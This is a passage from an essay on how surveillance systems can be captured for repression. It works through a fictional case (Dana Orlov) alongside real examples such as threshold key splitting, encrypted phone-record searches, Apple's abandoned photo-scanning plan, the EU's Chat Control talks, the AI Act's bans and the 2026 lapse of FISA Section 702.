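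Experts disagree about how much succession matters. Caplan thinks it was the main reason Soviet and Chinese communism changed. But Finnveden and colleagues mention a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power before old age becomes a problem. Abolishing ageing would therefore add little to the average dictator's rule, but it would matter a great deal for the few, like Stalin and Mao, whom nobody could remove. Hereditary rule has been another way to handle succession, and power in North Korea has passed from father to son twice. A reader quoted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* doubts that hereditary rule is reliable, because a ruthless founder's heirs will probably be less ruthless than he was.

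### Would a dictator build the system anyway?

A defender of protective monitoring can object that a dictator doesn't need to inherit a monitoring system, because he can order one built once he is in power. If so, inheriting one only saves him time and helps him avoid resistance to building it.

Inheriting a working monitoring and prediction system can greatly improve a new ruler's chance of keeping power. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that he needs five years to build one and has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each of them. He then has a 59 per cent chance of finishing it. If he instead inherits a system that cuts the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, his chance of lasting those five years is over 99 per cent, about 40 percentage points higher. If he could build the system in one year, inheriting it would raise his chance by only about 10 points.

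The time needed to build these systems varies widely. Russia's security service could not get a stable system for combining its data, while the Xinjiang platform was flagging large numbers of people about fifteen months after the contractor announced the deal. But the Chinese government already had a powerful police force and extensive surveillance there, so a new dictator in a country without them would probably take longer.

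He would also have to recruit people to build it, and each new contractor or official could refuse or warn others. Bostrom's standby plan would remove this resistance in advance, because the builders would have finished their work under a government they trusted.

A dictator also cannot go back and collect data from before he took power. If Dana Orlov went to a legal union rally three years before the coup, she had no reason to leave her phone at home, and an existing system may have stored her location. A system that starts after the coup will collect data only on people who have begun to be careful. Short retention periods would therefore reduce what a dictator inherits, even if he could replicate everything else.

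The objection is still strong where phone companies, advertisers and data brokers hold the same records. A new ruler could seize their data, and the protective system would save him only the work of linking it. AI strengthens the objection by making monitoring systems cheaper and faster to build, which reduces the advantage of inheriting one. People living under the dictator would be no safer as a result, since this means only that refusing to build the protective system would have done less to protect them.

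### Entrenchment is not lock-in

Many monitoring systems are hard to remove for more ordinary reasons. Suppose that Dana's government signs a ten-year contract for the bombing system, with a large penalty for leaving early. The supplier employs 4,000 people in marginal constituencies. Police officers who joined after the system was installed have never investigated a case without it, and no minister wants to be blamed for switching it off if an attack follows.

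If parliament reviews the system every five years and has a 20 per cent chance of ending it each time, the system will last 25 years on average. It may waste money or harm innocent people throughout that time. Such a system is entrenched but not locked in, because parliament can still end it whenever enough members are willing to accept the consequences. American towns have cancelled contracts for number-plate cameras, and Singapore closed its contact-tracing programme.

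*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar distinction in discussing how people might gradually hand control to AI. It argues that delegation and dependence are not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. By this standard, the penalty clause in Dana's country makes the arrangement harder to revise but does not remove the right to revise it.

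Entrenchment can still increase the danger. A system that survives for 25 years is available to every government elected in that time, including any that wants to misuse it. At an *h* of 0.5 per cent, the chance of capture over 25 years is about 12 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for a system that parliament closes after five.

Entrenchment can also gradually become lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution needn't be perfectly stable at the start. It could secure itself for a few decades and use that time to secure itself for longer, so there might never be an obvious moment when lock-in began. In Dana's country, this could start when the ministry used the system to vet candidates for parliament. The five-yearly review would still take place, but the ministry would have approved the members who voted in it.

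## Technical safeguards: splitting, limiting and recording access

Engineers can build some rules into a monitoring system so that an official cannot break them alone, or cannot break them at all. How much this protects people depends on who is trying to capture the system. A method that stops a thief may do nothing against a government that can give orders to everyone who runs the system.

### Structured transparency

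The general aim is to let people use information only for an agreed purpose. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of this idea, which Bostrom also relied on when he suggested safeguards for the Panopticon. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a suitcase is safe without anyone opening it, whereas an officer who searches the suitcase also sees the owner's medicines and letters.

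Trask and colleagues describe three obstacles. Anyone who receives a copy of data can use it for other purposes. It is also hard to share one fact without revealing others, as when a driver's licence that proves someone's age also shows their address. Finally, an inspector who checks for abuse usually has to see all the data, so someone then has to watch the inspector.

They divide the solution into five components and illustrate each with a letter. The bombing system in Dana Orlov's country could use all five.

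- Input privacy means that people can process information without being able to read it. An envelope lets postal workers deliver a letter unread. In the bombing system, a computer could check whether Dana's phone was near a crime scene while her location records stayed encrypted.
- Output privacy means that people who see a result cannot work out the private facts behind it. A letter writer achieves this by leaving things out. Suppose the police publish the number of high scores at the rail depot each week, and it rises from 40 to 41 just after Dana starts work there. Her colleagues could guess why. A method called differential privacy adds random errors to such figures, which strictly limits what anyone can infer about one person.
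- Input verification lets the recipient check where information came from, as a signature does on a letter. If the fertiliser shop signed its sales reports digitally, an officer could not invent a purchase.
- Output verification lets someone check that the processing was correct. A wax seal shows that nobody altered the letter on its way. An auditor could confirm that Dana's score of 0.83 came from the approved model, without seeing her file.
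- Flow governance settles who can change the rules. Trask and colleagues imagine sending the letter in a safe with a combination that only the recipient knows. In the bombing system, several bodies might have to agree before anyone could lower the alert threshold or choose a new target group.

Flow governance matters most for preventing capture, because the other four components can work perfectly in a system with a repressive purpose. A ministry could search encrypted messages for union members, learn only their names, and prove to an auditor that it had made no mistakes. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the tools "morally agnostic" and giving the example of someone who trains an algorithm on perfectly encrypted data, then uses the results to manipulate the people the data came from.

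### Splitting a key among five people

One way to share control is a threshold scheme, which splits a key so that a set number of holders must act together to use it. Suppose the police encrypt their linked records with a key, say the number 11 (a real key would be far longer). They want any three of five holders to be able to recover it, but not any two.

The designers choose a formula that equals 11 when *x* is zero, and pick its other two numbers at random:

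*f*(*x*) = 11 + 7*x* + 3*x*²

The designers do all the arithmetic modulo 17, meaning they divide each result by 17 and keep only the remainder. The first holder receives 4, the remainder of *f*(1) = 21. The other values are 37, 59, 87 and 121, so the other holders receive 3, 8, 2 and 2. The designers then destroy the formula.

For any formula of this type, *f*(0) = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3), because the terms in *x* and *x*² cancel out. The first three holders can therefore calculate *f*(0) as 3×4 − 3×3 + 8 = 11. Other groups of three use different multipliers. Holders two, three and four use 6, −8 and 3, which give 18 − 64 + 6 = −40. Adding 17 three times gives 11 again.

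Two holders together learn nothing about the key. The first two can work out that it is 3 + *f*(3), but *f*(3) could be any number from 0 to 16, and each would give a different key, so all 17 possible keys remain equally likely. By contrast, someone who steals half of a password can guess the rest much more easily.

If each holder independently has a 10 per cent chance of giving way to bribery or threats, the chance that exactly three give way is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 per cent. Adding the chances for four and five brings the total to about 0.9 per cent, less than a tenth of the risk with a single holder.

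The number of holders who must agree also affects how well the system protects people. If each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, a three-of-five scheme locks the police out in about 0.9 per cent of emergencies. Requiring all five would cut the risk of misuse to 1 in 100,000 but lock the police out in 41 per cent of emergencies, which would be a serious problem for a standby system like Bostrom's.

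These figures depend on the holders being independent. If one government can compel all five, there is no protection. Even a 5 per cent chance of this raises the overall risk from 0.9 to about 5.8 per cent, and adding more holders in the same country would hardly reduce it. If three of the holders lived abroad, the government could compel only two, but those three could then open the country's records without its consent or refuse to help in an emergency, which few governments would accept.

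A threshold scheme could be more useful against an invader. If three holders destroyed their shares before the invader reached them, nobody could read the encrypted records again. By comparison, the Dutch resistance destroyed only part of Amsterdam's population register with explosives. But destroying the shares would not affect unencrypted copies, such as those on handheld devices officers use every day.

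The scheme also doesn't control the key once the holders have reassembled it. Whoever does the calculation could keep the key and use it alone the next time. To prevent this, designers can have each holder do part of the decryption separately, so that the whole key never exists in one place.

### Searching encrypted location records

After a gang called the High Country Bandits robbed several banks, the FBI obtained records of the phones that had been near three of the banks when they were robbed, about 150,000 in all. Only one phone had been near all three, and its owner turned out to be one of the robbers. But the FBI also had the numbers of almost 150,000 innocent people, and the public does not know what it did with them.

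In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum designed a way to find the one phone without revealing the others. They later made it faster in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016). Several government agencies have to take part, and the records start out encrypted with keys from all of them. This initial encryption makes the same phone number look different each time, so nobody can spot repeats.

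Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds a temporary layer of a second type, which always turns the same number into the same code. When the last agency finishes, a phone that was near all three banks has the same code in all three lists, but nobody can read it yet. The agencies then count the matches. If there are far more than expected, any one of them can stop the search by deleting its temporary key. Otherwise they decrypt the matches and leave everything else encrypted.

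The second type of encryption raises a number to a secret power, divides the result by a fixed number and keeps the remainder. Suppose that Dana's phone number is 5, two agencies have the secret powers 3 and 7, and both divide by 23. The first agency turns 5 into 10, because 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. The second agency then turns 10 into 14. If the second agency goes first, it turns 5 into 17, and the first then turns 17 into 14. The order makes no difference, so Dana's phone number becomes 14 in every list, while the phone number 6 becomes 4. In practice the numbers are so large that nobody could feasibly work out the secret powers.

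In a test with three servers and 150,000 encrypted records, the search took 10.5 minutes, compared with 116.2 minutes for the original version. Even two hours would probably be acceptable in an investigation that lasts for days.

Segal and colleagues also developed an encrypted search for a suspect's contacts. If everyone phones 30 people, a search that goes three steps out from the suspect covers about 27,000. Popular phone numbers can make the total much larger, since everyone who calls the same pizza restaurant as the suspect is only two steps away. Their system can collect 27,000 encrypted contacts in under two minutes. Investigators can then compare these with another list, such as phones near a crime scene, and decrypt only the entries that appear on both.

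These searches are most useful when investigators have several precise clues. Suppose a city has a million phones, and each of three crime scenes has a random 5 per cent of them nearby. About 125 phones will be near all three by chance. Commuters who follow the same route every day would increase that number, and Dana would often be among the matches.

The method protects against capture only if at least one agency refuses to help with an improper search. A participating agency can also record how often the others search and how many people they identify. But if all the agencies answer to the same minister, they can look for phones that were near three opposition meetings as easily as for phones near three banks. The method also doesn't protect the phone companies' original records, so police don't need an encrypted search if the law still lets them demand those records directly, as the FBI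 did.

### A public log of secret orders

In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor for spying on a love interest and forging judges' signatures to keep the eavesdropping going for about a year. American courts often keep surveillance orders secret so that suspects don't find out about them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to notice a forged one. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, proposed that courts publish a cover sheet for each secret order, with basic facts such as the suspected crime and how long the order would stay secret.

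Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, propose a public log whose entries nobody could alter or delete. It would reveal less about each investigation but let outsiders check more. When a judge issued an order, the court would post the date on which its secrecy ended and a cryptographic commitment, which is a code the court calculates from the order and a random number. The code would reveal nothing about the order, but if the court later published a different document, anyone could see that the code did not match.

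The police would then post a commitment to the request they sent to a phone or internet company. They would add a zero-knowledge argument, a calculation that convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For instance, it could show that the police asked about the same email address the judge had approved, without disclosing the address. The company would do the same for the data it handed over. The Brooklyn prosecutor would have had trouble producing a valid argument, because no court would have posted a matching order.

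The courts could also publish totals without revealing any individual judge's figures. Each judge would split a number into twelve random-looking parts and send one to each of twelve regional appeals courts. As a simplified example, suppose there are three courts and only the last two digits of each sum count. A judge who has issued 7 orders might send out 52, 31 and 24, which add up to 107. Another judge, with 12 orders, might send 40, 5 and 67. Each court adds the two parts it received, giving 92, 36 and 91. These add up to 219, so the total is 19, and no court has learned either judge's number.

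Frankle and colleagues tested this with invented data on one computer that simulated the separate courts. The simulated appeals courts took less than 20 seconds to add up figures from 1,000 judges, slightly more than the whole federal judiciary. More complicated questions, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders for data from Google, took tens of minutes in the larger tests. This is fast enough, because companies and courts publish such statistics once or twice a year.

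Frankle and colleagues' log depends on the courts to record their orders honestly. It also needs a few institutions to create the keys for the zero-knowledge arguments and destroy the secret numbers used to make them, because anyone who knew those numbers could prove false statements. This is safe as long as at least one institution behaves properly. If the police and a company secretly work together, they can post nothing to the log. A judge might notice the missing entries if prosecutors used the data in court, but a government that wanted to blackmail or follow someone would never bring the data to court.

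A log also records only the people who use the official route. The intruders who tapped phones in Athens did not ask a judge, so they would have left no entries. If a government persuaded the courts to approve searches of the opposition, every entry would be valid. The totals might show a sudden increase in searches, which could help journalists and voters while they were still free to respond. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind the design, said the team hoped to develop a prototype with federal judges. Smith called the design a proof of concept.

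### Apple's plan to scan photos

Private messages and photos are a hard test for these methods. Many services use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message. This protects people from criminals and governments, but it stops companies from finding images of child sexual abuse. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would look for such images on users' phones before the phones uploaded them to its iCloud storage service.

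Apple planned to look only at photos that matched known abuse images. Each phone would convert a photo into a short code, called a hash, that stays the same if someone resizes the image or changes it slightly. The phone would then compare this code with a list of hashes of known abuse images. Cryptography would hide the result from both the phone and Apple until an account had about 30 matches. This resembled the threshold scheme described above, with matching photos in place of key holders. Apple's server would then reveal low-resolution copies of the matching photos and check them with a second, secret type of hash. An employee would look at them before reporting anyone.

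The threshold would have made accidental accusations very unlikely. If one innocent photo in a million matched by chance (an invented rate), someone with 20,000 photos would have about a 2 per cent chance of at least one false match. With a threshold of one, Apple would flag about 20 million out of a billion such users. The chance that any of them would get 30 independent false matches is practically zero.

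To make the list hard to misuse, Apple also planned to use the same list worldwide and include only images that child-protection organisations in two different jurisdictions had both supplied. This would stop one organisation, or a government that had captured it, from adding a photo of a banned demonstration.

In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security researchers argued that these protections were not enough, because someone could change the list of forbidden content without touching the cryptography. A government looking for dissidents might only need to add pictures of religious leaders or protests. The cryptography would still work as designed, and the system would report people who had those pictures.

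The two-jurisdiction rule might not prevent this, because governments can cooperate. Abelson and colleagues asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus both submitted the same list. Apple could also drop the rule or lower the threshold under pressure. It had already moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company, and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

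Outsiders would struggle to notice a change to the list, because possessing the images on it is illegal in many countries and so few people could check what the hashes represented. Apple suggested that an independent organisation might verify the list, but had not said which. People could use a published commitment, like those in Frankle and colleagues' log, to confirm that everyone had the same list, but not that a new entry was legitimate. The organisations would have to add entries regularly as they found new images.

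An attacker might even get a political image onto the list without the organisations' knowledge. Researchers recovered Apple's hashing method from existing phones within about two weeks, and people soon published pairs of different images with the same hash. Someone could alter a real abuse image to have the same hash as a protest photo, then make sure both organisations received it. Apple's human reviewers would probably notice the mistake, but this safeguard depends on Apple still wanting them to.

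Refusing to build a scanner offers some protection, but it may be limited, because a government that can force Apple to change its list may also be able to force it to write a scanner. French and Dutch police did something similar to EncroChat, a messaging app that drug dealers used, when they took over the server that sent out its updates. Still, a new scanner would be much easier to detect than a few extra hashes on an existing list, because researchers might find it on their phones, as they found Apple's hashing software. Engineers might also refuse to write it.

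The critics also doubted that scanning would catch determined offenders. In one experiment they cite, researchers could alter 99.9 per cent of the images they tested so that a scanner no longer recognised them, though people would hardly notice the changes. Scanning can still catch the many offenders who are careless. Facebook reported more than 20 million suspected cases in 2020, although nobody has published how many led to convictions.

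China had already used a scanner for more than its stated purpose. From 2009 it required new computers to include Green Dam, which it advertised as a pornography filter. The software also looked for political terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. It was so badly written that any website a user visited could take over the computer.

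Apple delayed its plan after researchers published attacks on the hashing method, and abandoned it in December 2022, according to a list of earlier posts in Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

### The European Union's proposal

The European Union has been arguing about message scanning since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law to combat child sexual abuse online. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that the law would have allowed authorities to order companies to scan messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones. In 2023 the European Parliament took the position that the orders should not cover encrypted messages. In October 2025 Denmark, then chairing the Council of national governments, proposed dropping mandatory orders.

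Temporary EU rules already let companies choose to scan unencrypted messages, and companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft do so. The rules lapsed in April 2026 after the European Parliament rejected an extension by a single vote. In July the EU restored them until 3 April 2028 but excluded end-to-end encrypted services, The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection* reports.

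Negotiators are now working on permanent rules. By late November, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), they had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted messages, but disagreed about what companies could search for in unencrypted ones. At least nine governments wanted to allow searches for known abuse images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. The Parliament wanted companies to search only for known images, and only in the messages of specific users, with approval in advance.

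Ireland, the current chair of the Council, then proposed combining the two approaches. Its paper of 27 November would make voluntary scanning permanent and add orders to search individual users or parts of a service for known and new images, according to heise online's *Chat scanning*. The German news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association warned that Ireland also wanted to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary rules, which might let companies scan messages on people's phones before encrypting them. It also reports that more than 600 scientists from 34 countries objected in an open letter.

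National ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss the Council's position, and the negotiators plan to finish on 8 December. There is no final agreement yet, and the provisional exclusion of encrypted messages is in doubt. If the talks fail, the temporary rules will continue until 2028.

The dispute over what companies may look for matters to capture because different kinds of scanner would be retargeted in different ways. A scanner for known images can find only pictures that match its list, so someone who captured it would need copies of the pictures they wanted to find. A scanner for new images can recognise pictures it has not seen before, but its owner would have to retrain it to look for protest banners. Software that detects grooming has to follow conversations. If it used a language model that applies a written policy, its owner could retarget it by editing the policy.

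Supporters of wider scanning can point to a real weakness in the Parliament's position. A list of known images will never reveal a child whose abuse nobody has yet reported, and searching only specific users would miss offenders whom nobody suspects. But anyone who took over the scanning would gain much less from targeted searches, because a company that scans a few hundred accounts has not built a system for reading everyone's messages.

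### Collecting less and deleting sooner

The simplest technical safeguard is not to collect the data. It is also the only one that needs no further cooperation from officials, courts or companies. If the phone company in Dana's country never recorded where phones were, no later government could use its records to trace her past movements. But the police also could not use location records to clear her of a bombing or to find the real bomber.

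Deleting old records limits what an intruder or a government can take, but it also hinders slow police investigations. If the company deletes locations after thirty days, an intruder who breaks in and quickly leaves gets only one month of Dana's movements, but one who stays for two years can copy the new records every day and keep them all. A government could also abolish the rule, though it couldn't recover records already deleted. If a group spent six months preparing an attack, the police would have lost the first five months of its movements by the time it was ready.

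Deletion works only if it covers every copy, including backups and files analysts have downloaded. It should also cover any prediction scores based on the data. But the Athens case is a good reason to keep records of who searched the system after the data is deleted.

Each safeguard in the table would work differently against the four routes of capture. The entries describe how each one would work if engineers had built it correctly and the system had no other protection.

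| Safeguard | Invader or new regime | Network intruder | Dishonest insider | Lawful owner who changes the purpose | Cost in protective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not collecting | Holds for the past, but new rulers can start collecting | Holds | Holds | Holds for the past, but the owner can start collecting | High: police cannot search for what nobody recorded |
| Deletion after 30 days | Limits the captor to the last month at first | Holds for older data, but an intruder who stays can copy each day's records | Limits searches to the last month, unless the insider keeps copies | Protects older data, but the owner can stop deleting | Moderate: weakens investigations of slow plots and old crimes |
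| Split keys | Holds if enough holders are out of reach or destroy their shares | Holds for stored data, but not for records already open for use | Holds unless enough holders cooperate | Fails if the owner can compel or replace enough holders | Low to moderate: slows urgent searches and may lock police out |
| Encrypted search | Fails if the captor controls every agency or the original records | Holds unless the intruder reaches every agency or the original records | Holds against one official acting alone | Fails if every agency obeys | Moderate: works only for certain searches and needs precise clues |
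| Public logs | Fails, because new rulers can ignore the log | Fails if the intruder avoids the official route | Deters and exposes misuse, unless police and company collude | May expose misuse, but cannot stop it | Low: entries may occasionally warn a suspect |

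## Legal and institutional safeguards

Split keys and encrypted searches offer little protection from a system's owner who can command every keyholder. Limits on the owner have to come from law, and from judges, inspectors and legislators who can enforce it.

### Six legal tools

Legislators mainly use six tools against capture. The table applies each to the bombing system in Dana Orlov's country. The last column describes what would happen if the people responsible did nothing, perhaps because the government had left their posts empty.

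| Tool | A rule for the bombing system | If the people responsible do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Police may use the linked records only to prevent bombings | The ministry decides for itself what counts as preventing bombings |
| Warrants | A judge must approve each search of a named person's file | Nobody can lawfully search a file |
| Bans | No one may score people for their political activity | The ministry can ignore the ban |
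| Expiry dates | The power to run the system ends after three years unless parliament renews it | The power ends |
| Compulsory deletion | The phone company's software erases locations after thirty days | The software keeps erasing them |
| Independent inspection | An inspector reads the search logs and publishes her findings | Nobody outside the ministry learns of misuse |

Warrants, expiry dates and automatic deletion protect people even when the overseers are absent, as long as officials obey the law. Purpose limitation, bans and inspection work only if somebody acts. These are easier for a government to defeat, because it can usually prevent a decision more easily than it can obtain one. For example, it can leave an inspector's post vacant for years, but it may never find a judge who will approve a search of the opposition's files.

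### The European Union's bans on prediction and live face recognition

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means evaluating someone by automatically processing their personal data, such as their purchases and movements. Giving Dana a score of 0.83 would probably break this rule, because the model relied on her fertiliser and her phone's location, neither of which was evidence of a crime.

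Police may still use software to help an officer assess a suspect when the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. If they had found detonators in Dana's shed, they could use the software to help assess her. A ministry might also exploit the word "solely" by adding an anonymous tip to every file and claiming that the scores no longer depended on profiling alone. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crimes will happen if they don't assess individuals.

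Article 5 also forbids police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism; and to search for suspects in listed crimes, such as murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. In an emergency, police can start before applying for approval, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results.

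These conditions restrict each search, but a country that wants to use the exceptions still has to install the cameras and the matching software. If a city installed them to find abducted children, anyone who later took control of the system for repression would already have most of the equipment needed to identify and locate protesters.

Hungary provided an early test of the AI Act in March 2025, when its parliament restricted LGBTQ events and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned ones. Civil liberties groups argued that this use of face recognition broke Article 5 of the Act. Part of the dispute was whether the system counted as live, because police would send still images to a forensic institute for matching. In June well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest anyway, and police announced in July that they would not punish them. The size of the crowd probably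 protected the marchers more than the Act did, since the Act's penalties did not apply until August.

The Act's largest gap is that it does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If Dana's government moved the bombing system from the police to the intelligence service, Article 5 would no longer apply, even though the software and files would be the same. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights would still bind the service, and the Act would apply again if police borrowed the system for ordinary crimes. Penalties are also less certain for states than for companies. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides how far to fine its own public bodies.

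### Deletion that does not wait for a request

In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not indefinitely keep the DNA profiles of people it had never convicted. Parliament changed the law in 2012, and officials removed more than 1.7 million profiles from the national database. The same year the High Court ruled against London's police for keeping photographs of unconvicted people. The government responded in 2017, but mostly left those people to apply for deletion themselves. Many of their photographs therefore stayed in a police database that face-recognition software can search.

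A legislature can also cancel a duty to delete data before it takes effect. In January 2022 the EU's data protection supervisor ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data on people with no established link to crime, and gave it a year to deal with what it already held. In June a new EU regulation allowed Europol to keep using much of that data if the supplying countries asked, even though the people in the files had no more connection with crime than before. The supervisor was independent and had used its strongest power, but the legislators could change the rule it was enforcing. They did so openly, which makes this hard to call capture.

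### The Privacy Act and the data market

The Privacy Act of 1974, the main US purpose limitation law, generally forbids a federal agency to disclose a person's record without their written consent, even to another agency. Its widest exception allows any "routine use" compatible with the agency's reason for collecting the record. Each agency writes its own list of routine uses, so the agency that wants to share the data is also the first to define the purpose that limits sharing. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents. Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *To Unmake the Surveillance State, Rethink the Privacy Act* that the Act urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

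Judges can enforce the Privacy Act, as one did in October 2026 when she struck down the Justice Department's collection of state voter files. But people whose records an agency has misused may get no compensation. Officials who compared pilots' records with Social Security files discovered that one pilot, Stanmore Cooper, had hidden his HIV infection from the aviation regulator. A judge found that the agencies had broken the Act, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that Cooper could not recover damages for distress, the only harm he claimed. The threat of such lawsuits therefore does little to deter an agency that expects to cause embarrassment but no financial loss.

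Agencies can also avoid warrant rules by buying location data. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to stop this, but the bill died in the Senate. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases, though its law doesn't bind federal agencies.

### An expiry date that did not stop collection

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. A surveillance court approved the general procedures once a year. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target wrote to an American, the agencies collected that conversation too, and the FBI could later search the collection for the American by name without asking a judge.

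The FBI used these searches for much more than catching spies. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, by the pseudonymous writer Locke Step, recounts an April 2022 court opinion that found over 278,000 improper searches. Laperruque (2025), a privacy advocate, told a congressional hearing that the FBI and other agencies had improperly searched for peaceful protesters, journalists, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Another target was a state judge who had reported civil rights violations to the FBI.

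When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, a proposal to require warrants to search for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212–212 vote. Congress instead wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law. The FBI's count of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, but the count omits some searches. According to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours a warrant requirement, the FBI had a filter that could pick out an American's messages without anyone counting, approving or auditing the search. The Justice Department discovered this in August 2024, and the FBI switched the filter off early in 2025.

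In March 2026 the surveillance court again objected to filters but allowed another year of collection. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary, but had published neither by late October. As a result, Congress was debating renewal without a public version of the court's latest criticism.

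Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date to force that debate. In April 2026 it could not agree on a long renewal and passed two short ones, the second for 45 days, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected another extension by 218 votes to 198. Democrats refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator loyal to Trump, was acting director of national intelligence, and some Republicans wanted a warrant requirement. Section 702 lapsed the next day for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008.

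Collection under FISA Section 702 continued after the law lapsed because existing court orders remain valid until they expire. The surveillance court had approved the latest on 17 March 2026, so the agencies could keep collecting for another 278 days after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes a 2008 precedent in which the court ruled that orders to companies under an earlier law were still enforceable after that law had expired. Congress could prevent this by making the orders end with the law, but then a one-day delay in renewing it would cut off intelligence on every target at once.

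If Congress does not act by 17 March 2027, the agencies will generally need an individual court order for each target and probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many targets would not meet that standard. If each application took ten hours of staff time, applying for all 350,000 targets would occupy about 2,000 people for a year. An expiry date could therefore still limit surveillance meaningfully. But two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to identify other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

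In early December Congress was still considering whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill. The lapse did not stop collection, but it seems to have strengthened the law's critics. Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant requirement for years, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). An earlier expiry had a clearer result, when the NSA's authority to collect Americans' phone records in bulk lapsed in June 2015 and Congress then passed a law that ended the programme.

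### Do tighter limits cost lives?

In November 2026 the attorney general and the directors of national intelligence and the CIA warned Congress that delay in restoring Section 702, which had lapsed, endangered people at home and troops abroad. Adam Klein of the Strauss Center, a research centre in Texas, called the lapse "an untested experiment" at a time of serious threats. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the government also says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702.

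The briefing figure is evidence that the agencies use the material heavily, but it does not measure how many attacks they prevented. Individual cases are more informative. In 2009 the NSA was using Section 702 to read the email of an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan when a message arrived from someone in America asking for advice on making explosives. The FBI traced it to Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to secret files, found about thirty cases in which Section 702 had revealed a previously unknown terrorist or plot. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

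These cases are good evidence for collecting foreigners' messages, which most supporters of a warrant requirement accept. They are weaker evidence on the requirement itself, which would apply only to later searches for Americans. The NSA found Zazi's message because it was monitoring the person he wrote to.

There is also some evidence that the searches help. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), the board's staff learned of several threats to life and infrastructure that officials had stopped with the help of searches for information about Americans. But a judge might have approved those searches without delay. To measure how much a warrant rule would have hindered the agents, someone would have to check in each case what they knew when they searched.

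The volume of searches is now a weaker objection to requiring judges to approve them. At the 2022 rate, judges would have had to consider about 330 applications a day. At the 2025 rate, they would have about 20, if the count is complete and agents searched as often as before. Timing is a more serious problem, because an agent starting an investigation may have only a name and no evidence yet that would satisfy a judge. An emergency exception would help when an attack seemed imminent, but not when the search was meant to find out whether there was a threat.

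The lapse has provided little evidence so far. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. But the old court orders were still in force, so his testimony does not show what would happen without them.

### A watchdog with one member

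The oversight board that examined those cases can no longer work as it did. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed its Democratic members, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. The board normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight business.

In 2023 the full board found that Section 702 posed "significant privacy and civil liberties risks", especially through searches for Americans, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. Three members wanted the surveillance court to approve such searches, but Williams and another member disagreed in the same report. The 2026 report was written by the staff under a policy for operating without a quorum. It emphasised the value of Section 702 and warned that the fall in searches might mean agents were hesitating when they should search, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence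 questions* (2026).

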